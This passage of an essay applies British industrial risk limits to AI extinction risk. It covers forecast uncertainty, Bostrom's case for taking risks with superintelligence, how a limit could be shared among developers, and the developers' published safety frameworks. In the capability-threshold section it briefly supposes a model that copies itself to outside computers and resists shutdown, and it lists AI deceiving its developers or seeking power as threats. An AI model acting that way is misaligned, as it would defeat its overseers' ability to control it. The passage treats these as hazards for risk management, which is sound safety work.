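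Another reader wanted error ranges. If the 3.7% chance of dying because of AI within thirty years could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, AI's share of the man's risk of an early death could be anywhere from 6% to 87%, instead of 41%. The author asked what such a range would mean, since a probability of 5% already expresses uncertainty about whether the event will happen. His best answer was that the range might describe what he would believe after thinking much longer. If so, a wide range means that new evidence could easily move the estimate, but anyone who has to decide today still needs a single number.

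The tenfold error undermines the 41% more than it undermines the comparison with the upper limit. At the bottom of the range, a 0.37% risk over thirty years is about 1 in 8,100 per year, still slightly above the limit if the catastrophe kills everyone. At the top, a 37% risk is about 1 in 65 per year.

Some published estimates of other dangers have varied far more. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. In one case, scientists disagreed about the chance that research on modified flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both sides multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure, but they disagreed about these inputs, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

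The review also covers the "doomsday argument", which uses our position in history, rather than evidence about any particular hazard, to estimate how long humanity will last. One version gives a less than 2.5% chance of extinction within the next 5,100 years, and another gives a 20% chance of extinction this century. At a constant rate, the first is less than 1 in 200,000 per year, which is below the upper limit, and the second is about 1 in 449 per year, which is above it. Beard and colleagues gave such arguments very low marks for rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness. They found no single best method, but recommended wider use of structured expert judgement, including the Delphi method.

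### A plant-style model of AI

A preprint from June 2026 applied methods from plant safety to the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. It lists six threats, such as AI systems that seek power or deceive their developers, and gives each one a starting probability. Two or three barriers, such as shutdown switches or international rules, may stop each threat. The chance that a threat gets through is its starting probability multiplied by each barrier's chance of failing. A threat with a 20% starting probability and three barriers that each fail half the time would contribute

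0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%.

The chance of losing control is the sum of the probabilities of the six threats. The researchers drew every input at random from a range of expert opinion and repeated the calculation 1,000 times. The median was 12.8%, and 90% of the results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

All the inputs behind that interval are judgements rather than measurements. The interval is narrow because high draws for some inputs cancel low draws for others. Real errors may not cancel, since experts who underestimate one threat may well underestimate the others. When the researchers set all six starting probabilities to the bottom of their ranges, the result fell to about 8.2%, and when they set them all to the top, it rose to about 17.9%, a spread three times as wide as the published interval.

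The barriers could also fail together. Techniques for keeping AI systems to their intended goals are a barrier against three of the six threats, so one flaw in them could let all three through. If the three barriers in the example above always failed together, the threat would contribute 10% instead of 2.5%. The model is useful for seeing which assumptions matter most, but its narrow interval doesn't make the 12.8% more reliable than the survey answers and expert opinions behind it. The 12.8% is also the chance of losing control, not of dying.

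### Judgement in plant estimates

Risk estimates for industrial plants depend on judgement more than the contrast with AI suggests. The HSE warns that accident records can mislead if they contain too few cases or include accidents that developed differently from the one in question. Changes in technology can also make an old accident rate irrelevant. Where nobody can test competing models of a failure, the HSE calls expert judgement "paramount" and says that confidence depends on how assessors select the experts and manage bias. Surveys that most researchers don't answer and interviews arranged through personal contacts don't meet that standard well.

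Nuclear engineers can use past accidents to correct their risk estimates. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, about one per 4,000 reactor-years. A model that gave those older designs a rate of one per million reactor-years would clearly be wrong. Nobody could correct a forecast of extinction in this way. A long period of survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, as Beard and colleagues explain, because people can only look back on a history in which they survived. Smaller AI accidents could still test parts of a forecast, such as how often safeguards fail.

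### How wrong an estimate would have to be

Weak evidence is less likely to change the verdict the further an estimate is from the limit. Between the end of 2026 and the end of 2100, a yearly risk at the upper limit adds up to 0.74%, and one at the lower limit adds up to 0.0074%. Dividing an estimate by each total gives how many times too high the estimate would have to be for the true risk to equal that limit.

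| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Error needed to reach the upper limit | Error needed to reach the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 times too high | 1,350 times too high |
| 3% | 4 times too high | 405 times too high |
| 0.38% | Already below it | 51 times too high |

The 3% and 0.38% are the median forecasts of the AI experts and the superforecasters, respectively, in the 2022 tournament. Counting from 2022 instead of 2026 would change the factors by about 5%.

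Ord thought his AI estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Dividing the 10% and the 3% by three would leave both above the upper limit, while multiplying the 0.38% by three would raise it to 1.14%, which is also above the limit. An eightfold error, the size of the gap between the two groups' medians, would be enough to bring the 3% below the limit but not the 10%. An error like the one in the flu dispute could move any of these figures across the limit, so the comparisons hold only for someone who thinks the forecasts are at least roughly the right size.

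Someone can doubt a forecast and still estimate a risk above the limit. Suppose they think the 10% forecast is either right or worthless, and that the true risk is zero if it is worthless. If they consider both equally likely, their estimate is 5%, almost seven times the 0.74% total at the upper limit. They would have to be about 93% sure that the forecast was worthless for their estimate to fall to that total. For the 3% forecast, they would have to be about 75% sure.

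Uncertainty can raise the estimate. If a forecast of 3% is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the average of 0.3% and 30% is about 15%. Nearly all of that average comes from the 30%, so anyone who argues this way needs a good reason to take the 30% seriously.

### Precaution without a reliable number

When nobody can estimate a hazard's likelihood with confidence, the HSE applies the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to take preventive action. There must be good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, based on either evidence or a plausible account of how it would happen. Assessors then construct credible scenarios and make assumptions about their consequences and likelihood. For example, they may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer and put it under very strict controls. When the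 likelihood is extremely uncertain, they assume that the event will happen and consider only its consequences.

AI could qualify for this procedure if the arguments for how it might cause extinction are sound, but many people dispute them. If a regulator simply assumed that extinction would happen, every AI system would exceed the yearly limit, so the comparison would be pointless. The HSE also acknowledges the criticism that worst-case assumptions can exaggerate risks, cause needless alarm and lead to disproportionate costs. The procedure supports strong safeguards more than it supports any particular yearly figure.

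Regulators can also act without a numerical risk estimate, as in the ban on 2-naphthylamine. The HSE says that Britain's nuclear inspectors would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, because losing liquid cooling water could make the nuclear reaction speed up uncontrollably. An inspector might similarly refuse to license an AI system that resisted attempts to shut it down.

### Lives that AI might save

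Under the HSE's framework, benefits can justify a risk in the tolerable region, but they can justify a risk above the upper limit only in exceptional cases. A regulator following this framework could weigh AI's medical benefits against a risk of 1 in 20,000 per year, but not normally against a risk of 1 in 950.

This can seem perverse, because more people die if we refuse a technology that saves more people than it kills. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 1 in 132 people alive. The next table shows what share of these deaths AI would have to prevent each year to offset the expected deaths it causes, if the catastrophe is extinction.

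| Chance of extinction | Yearly risk | Expected deaths per year | Share of ordinary deaths AI must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% over 78 years | 1 in 20,500 | 400,000 | 0.6% |
| 3% over 78 years | 1 in 2,560 | 3.2 million | 5% |
| 10% over 100 years | 1 in 950 | 8.6 million | 14% |
| 10% over 5 years | 1 in 48 | 171 million | More than all of them |

At the upper limit, AI would have to prevent about 1.3% of ordinary deaths to offset the risk. Preventing 14% would be a huge achievement, but a technology that could cure major diseases could conceivably do it. If the whole 10% risk falls within five years, no medical progress could offset it during those years, and the benefits would have to come later.

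The benefits would also be uneven, which a regulator who looked only at the average would miss. A British man of 80 has an ordinary yearly risk of death of 1 in 18, so AI would only need to reduce that by about 2% to offset an extinction risk of 1 in 950. For a British woman of 20, that same extinction risk is over four times her ordinary risk, so her risk this year would rise even if AI prevented every other cause of death.

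Measured by life expectancy, the young woman could still benefit from AI even if the risk were far above the upper limit. She has about 63 years left on average, so a single 10% chance of immediate death lowers her life expectancy by 6.3 years. If she survives, AI must give her more than seven extra years to outweigh that loss, because 0.9 × 70 = 63. A woman of 80 with ten years left could benefit too, and would need just over one extra year.

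### Bostrom's case for taking a large risk

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis of the same trade-off, found that risks of a few percent could easily turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity. Bostrom goes much further. He compares the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky heart surgery for a patient who would otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, life expectancy rises when

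(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

Bostrom does not claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. The simple model compares only launching now with never launching, so he also considers waiting while researchers make the systems safer. Each year of waiting lowers the risk from the launch, but some people die before they can benefit. In most of his examples the best delay is less than ten years, though it is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. He also finds that a pause of months or a few years is often worthwhile once the systems exist, because researchers could then study them directly. A regulator who applied the ALARP principle might ask for the same pause.

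Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year to give people an average of 40 remaining years. The actual rate is about 0.76%, less than a third of that, because most people alive are far from old age, when most deaths occur. Without his later adjustments for quality of life and impatience, a year's delay at the model's death rate is worthwhile only if it cuts a 10% risk to below about 7.8%. At the actual death rate, cutting the risk to 9.4% would be enough.

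The medical benefits also count in favor of taking the risk only if they can't be had without it. Bostrom notes that if less dangerous AI, or ordinary research, produced effective treatments for ageing, people could reasonably wait much longer. In one of his examples, where the rate of age-related decline is about to fall by 90%, postponing superintelligence for 50 years might make sense.

Critics object mainly to what Bostrom leaves out. The mathematician Haggstrom argues in *Full speed ahead!* that many people care about future generations, whom Bostrom excludes by considering only people alive today. On LessWrong, a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a similar point about parents who want their children to be happy and people who want the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He replied that he would not endorse considering only people alive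 today as his overall view, but that it was worth studying as one part of a more complicated ethical position.

The restriction to living people matters less here, because the HSE's individual limits also protect living people. Bostrom's argument conflicts with the upper limit because he adds up gains and losses across everyone, while the limit is based on equity.

A supporter of Bostrom could say that 170,000 deaths a day are an exceptional reason to go above the limit. The HSE's exception for emergency services is a poor precedent, because rescuers accept their risks as part of their work, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence would also kill people who had refused to take part. The exception could also become routine. *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that if benefits can justify one risk of extinction, they can justify the next, until one of the gambles fails. A hundred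 separate risks of 1% give a 63% chance of extinction. A commenter on that piece pointed out that the argument is weaker if the first success removes the need for further gambles.

### Consent

The surgery comparison leaves out the patient's right to refuse. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 10% death rate if the patient agrees, but may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the odds are good. Launching a dangerous superintelligence would also endanger people who had not agreed to the risk.

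The HSE's upper limit applies to people in that position and is worded on the assumption that the activity benefits society. A developer who cites AI's benefits as a reason to exceed the limit is therefore asking for an allowance that the HSE has already made.

Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Such a vote would make the decision more legitimate than if a few companies made it, but the decision would still impose the risk on everyone who voted against it. The HSE does not require unanimity for tolerable risks either, and says that society can be willing to live with a risk that some people would not agree to take.

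Voters would also have different interests. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, while healthy, comfortable people have less need to hurry. A majority vote could therefore delay treatments that older people need to survive, or expose the young to a risk they would rather avoid. Bostrom sees no risk-free option, because people die either way. The HSE's limits apply to risks that an activity creates, and a failure to cure ageing does not count as one.

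It is also unclear whether people would accept the gamble. Haggstrom expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years, but he cites no survey to support this. Voters would also need a reasonable idea of the risk to give informed consent, and forecasters disagree widely about it.

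## Applying a yearly limit to one AI developer or model

British regulators usually apply the individual limits to one site or activity, and Koessler and colleagues cite the two limits as risks per plant per year. A nuclear operator can assess its own plant mostly in isolation because few people live close to several plants. AI developers differ because each person is exposed to the risk from all of them at once, and an estimate such as "10% this century" covers them all. If a regulator allowed each of ten developers the full 1 in 10,000, one person could face a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000.

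Before holding one company or model to the limit, a regulator would therefore have to decide how much of the limit that company or model may use.

### Targets for a single accident

Chemical engineers have the same problem on a smaller scale. They often study one possible accident, such as an overfilled tank, while the published limits cover every hazard on the site. The safety consultants Nicholls and Smith (2020) warn in *Confusion over Risk Criteria* that comparing the risk of one accident with a limit for the whole site is meaningless without an adjustment.

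Engineers can add up the risks from all the accidents on a site and compare the total with the limit. For individual risk, they also need to know how long each worker spends in each area. Nicholls and Smith call this difficult, time-consuming and unlikely to give a correct answer.

The alternative is a stricter target for each accident. The consultants start from the HSE's criterion for accidents that kill 50 people and scale it in inverse proportion to the number of deaths. For accidents that kill one person, this gives a site-wide limit of 1 in 100 per year and a broadly acceptable risk below 1 in 10,000. They divide both figures by ten, on the usual assumption of ten similar accidents per site, to get 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 for each accident. An existing site should aim for the middle of that range, 1 in 10,000, and a new site for 1 in 100,000.

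Nicholls and Smith caution that assuming ten accidents is not appropriate for every site. For AI, the corresponding figures are the number of developers and how often they release systems, and both can change within a year.

### Sharing the limit equally

Suppose ten companies build the most capable AI systems, and a regulator divides the upper limit equally between them. Each company may then create a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. If each makes five major releases a year, each release may add 1 in 500,000, because

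10 developers × 5 releases × 1/500,000 = 1/10,000.

The table does the same for two stricter limits.

| Limit for all AI, per year | Share of each developer, per year | Share of each release |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Benchmark for new nuclear stations, 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 5 million |
| Lower limit, 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50 million |

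Dividing the limit does not change whether AI as a whole exceeds it. A 10% chance of extinction over a hundred years is 1 in 950 per year, more than ten times the upper limit. If fifty releases a year share that risk equally, each carries a risk of 1 in 47,500, which is also more than ten times its share of the limit. But if developers compared 1 in 47,500 with the undivided limit, each would conclude that its model was almost five times safer than necessary, and all fifty releases could pass.

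A regulator could also divide the limit by cause. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit should be stricter if it covers fewer kinds of accident, and give the example of American rocket launches. The regulator there replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 (100 in a million). The total is about the same, but operators have more freedom. For example, a launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and none from the other two causes would meet the new limit but would have broken the old one for debris.

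A joint limit for all AI developers would have a similar advantage, since one developer could use the part of the limit that a more careful developer left unused. However, knowing how much was left would require reliable risk estimates from every developer.

Equal shares are simple but arbitrary. An eleventh developer would reduce each share to 1 in 110,000 even if the other ten became no riskier, and a company could double the allowance for one product by splitting it into two releases. A regulator might prefer to give more of the limit to companies whose systems bring greater benefits. Maritime regulators have tried something similar, using the aviation industry's revenue as a measure of benefit to calculate how much benefit should accompany each expected death. Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would work for AI, because it may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific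 advances.

### Shared causes

Developers may use the same training methods, safety tests and suppliers, so one flaw could affect them all. These shared causes make it easier to underestimate each developer's share. If each share is correct, shared causes do not make the sum too low. If one flaw caused ten systems to fail together, there would be one catastrophe instead of ten, so the chance of a catastrophe would be smaller than the sum.

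Suppose a model has a flaw that will kill everyone unless one of two tests detects it, and each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1 in a million, or half the release's share. Now suppose both tests rely on the same software, and a fault in that software causes half of each test's misses. The chance that both miss the flaw is then about 1 in 2,000, or 250 times the release's share.

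*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such connections. It recommends methods such as Bayesian networks, which represent how one event changes the probability of another. If all ten developers use the faulty software, all ten estimates may be too low for the same reason, so their agreement would not show that they are accurate.

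Some accidents might also require systems from more than one company. For example, two countries' military AI systems could start a war by reacting to each other's actions. Neither developer could estimate that risk by testing only its own model.

### Races between developers

A developer might argue that its new model adds almost no risk because a competitor is about to release a similar one. If a regulator accepted this argument from everyone, ten developers could each report an added risk near zero while the total risk was far above the limit. Koessler and colleagues warn that each developer might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

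Companies already make comparisons of this kind, often by assessing "marginal risk", the increase over some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If the baseline keeps moving, the total risk can rise without any single release looking dangerous. For example, if a company allows each release to be 10% riskier than the one before, the risk per release could grow more than tenfold after 25 releases, which would take six months at 50 releases a year.

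A release can also make other companies' systems more dangerous. Suppose ten companies each plan a release that would use exactly its share of the limit. If the first release leads the other nine companies to shorten their safety tests, and this doubles the risk of their releases, it adds nine shares to the total beyond its own. Koessler and colleagues describe the option of counting only direct effects. Under that rule, none of the nine extra shares would count against the first company.

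### Risks before and after release

A limit of 1 in 500,000 per release works only if it covers the model's total risk for as long as people can use it. If each model instead carries that risk every year and stays in use for three years, each developer has fifteen models in use at once. The ten developers together then create a yearly risk of 150 in 500,000, or about 1 in 3,300, which is three times the upper limit even though every model meets its target each year.

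Withdrawing an old model would end most of its risk. But a developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because other people will have copies.

A yearly limit can also miss delayed harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit companies' yearly planning, but note that developing a biological weapon can take several years. A twelve-month assessment could therefore leave out an attack that the model helped someone start preparing.

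Safety engineers normally deal with this by examining a system from its design to its retirement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises much of the work on AI "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, for concentrating on the moment of release. It compares AI with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, so tests before release are only one part of the argument.

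Some of the danger may also come before release. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, as Ziosi and colleagues note, and outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. A yearly limit on everything a developer runs would cover internal systems and old models, so it would be harder to evade than a limit on each release.

### Proposals for using risk limits

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set limits on risk but, for now, rely mainly on *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Developers can test what a model can do much more reliably than they can estimate how many people it will kill. The risk limit helps them decide where to set the capability thresholds.

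A model might be able to copy itself to outside computers and resist being shut down. Suppose its developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will do this against the developer's wishes, and a 1 in 50 chance that extinction follows if it does. The combined risk is 1 in 50,000, ten times the release's share of the upper limit. The developer could then make this ability a capability threshold and refuse to release any model that has it without safeguards that cut the risk at least tenfold. Staff would test for the ability and the safeguards, and would not have to recalculate the chance of extinction for every model.

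The threshold is only as reliable as the two probability estimates it depends on, and a company has an incentive to choose low ones. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies have each assessor estimate only one step. An assessor who estimates only how likely terrorists are to acquire a pathogen has less opportunity to adjust the final answer.

For the same reason, they want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them. Exceeding a limit might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to stop the release. Under their proposal, a company could also keep a capability threshold that appeared to allow too much risk if the capability had substantial benefits. The HSE treats risks above its upper limit much more strictly.

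Touzet and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement. Developers would model the ways their systems could cause harm and estimate the probability and severity of each. Independent experts would audit these risk models, and a regulator would compare the results with limits set in advance before deciding whether to allow a release. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of limits to policymakers.

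Touzet and colleagues also argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, which would mean that no part of a yearly limit could be allotted to extinction. In support, they point out that safety-critical industries combine probabilities with fixed requirements. For example, an airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off. This requirement ensures that the aircraft can survive one particular failure, but crashes remain possible, and aviation still sets numerical limits for catastrophic failures. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can currently give firm guarantees about advanced AI, so requiring a probability of zero would amount to a ban until research made such guarantees possible.

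Feakins and colleagues describe a similar difficulty: if extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it makes the risk infinite. They suggest that the ALARP principle eases the problem, but if the harm is infinite, no finite cost can be grossly disproportionate to reducing it. A fixed limit on probability avoids the problem because it can be applied without putting a value on extinction.

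None of these proposals settles how to combine different kinds of harm. Ziosi and colleagues ask whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable, or whether a large enough reduction in another risk could compensate for it. Some established methods allow such trade-offs. Combining harms is simple when measuring individual risk of death, because deaths from a pandemic and deaths from a war count equally. But this measure leaves out discrimination and loss of privacy, which a regulator would have to judge separately.

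### What developers say they would tolerate

A yearly limit would be easier to apply if AI companies stated how much risk they were willing to create. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the published safety policies of twelve developers. They worked at SaferAI, which also employed most of Touzet's team and helped write one of the twelve policies, G42's.

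No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. Several described only the severity:

- **OpenAI** counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **xAI** set its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It gave no tolerance for loss of control.
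- **Meta** listed catastrophic outcomes that it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud, and hoped that research would make risks easier to quantify.
- **Google DeepMind** set no criteria for acceptable risk from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. It described its thresholds for that danger as exploratory.

These statements cannot be compared with the HSE's limits because they give no probability. One accident a year that killed a hundred people would add only about 1 in 82 million to the average person's yearly risk of death. An event that killed everyone would also be above xAI's threshold for misuse, but xAI did not specify in its policy how much less likely that event would have to be than a smaller one.

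The review scored written commitments, so a company could have an unpublished internal limit. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, and none documented a process for choosing one. The reviewers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation.

These policies increasingly have legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer whose policy states no limit on probability cannot be fined under this rule for exceeding one.

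As of April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers still mostly decided what was acceptable by looking at capabilities and often ignored outside factors, such as who might want to misuse a model. Feakins and colleagues wrote in March that the industry still lacked established standards from which developers could derive safety requirements.

### What the European code requires

Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a policy for managing severe risks. Under the code, they should apply criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin, and explain why they are going ahead with a release. If the risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards, halt the release or withdraw the model.

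The code does not require a numerical estimate. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it accepts a rating such as "moderate" or "critical", a combination such as an unlikely event with a high impact, or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Only the last includes a number that could be used to calculate one person's yearly risk of death, and the calculation would also need a time period and a death toll.

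A developer could go further than the code requires. If it adopted 1 in 100,000 per year as its criterion, with a tenfold safety margin, it would proceed only when its estimated risk was below 1 in a million. A regulator would still need to coordinate different companies' criteria. If ten developers each chose 1 in 10,000 because it is the familiar British limit, they could all meet their own criteria while together exposing everyone to ten times that risk.
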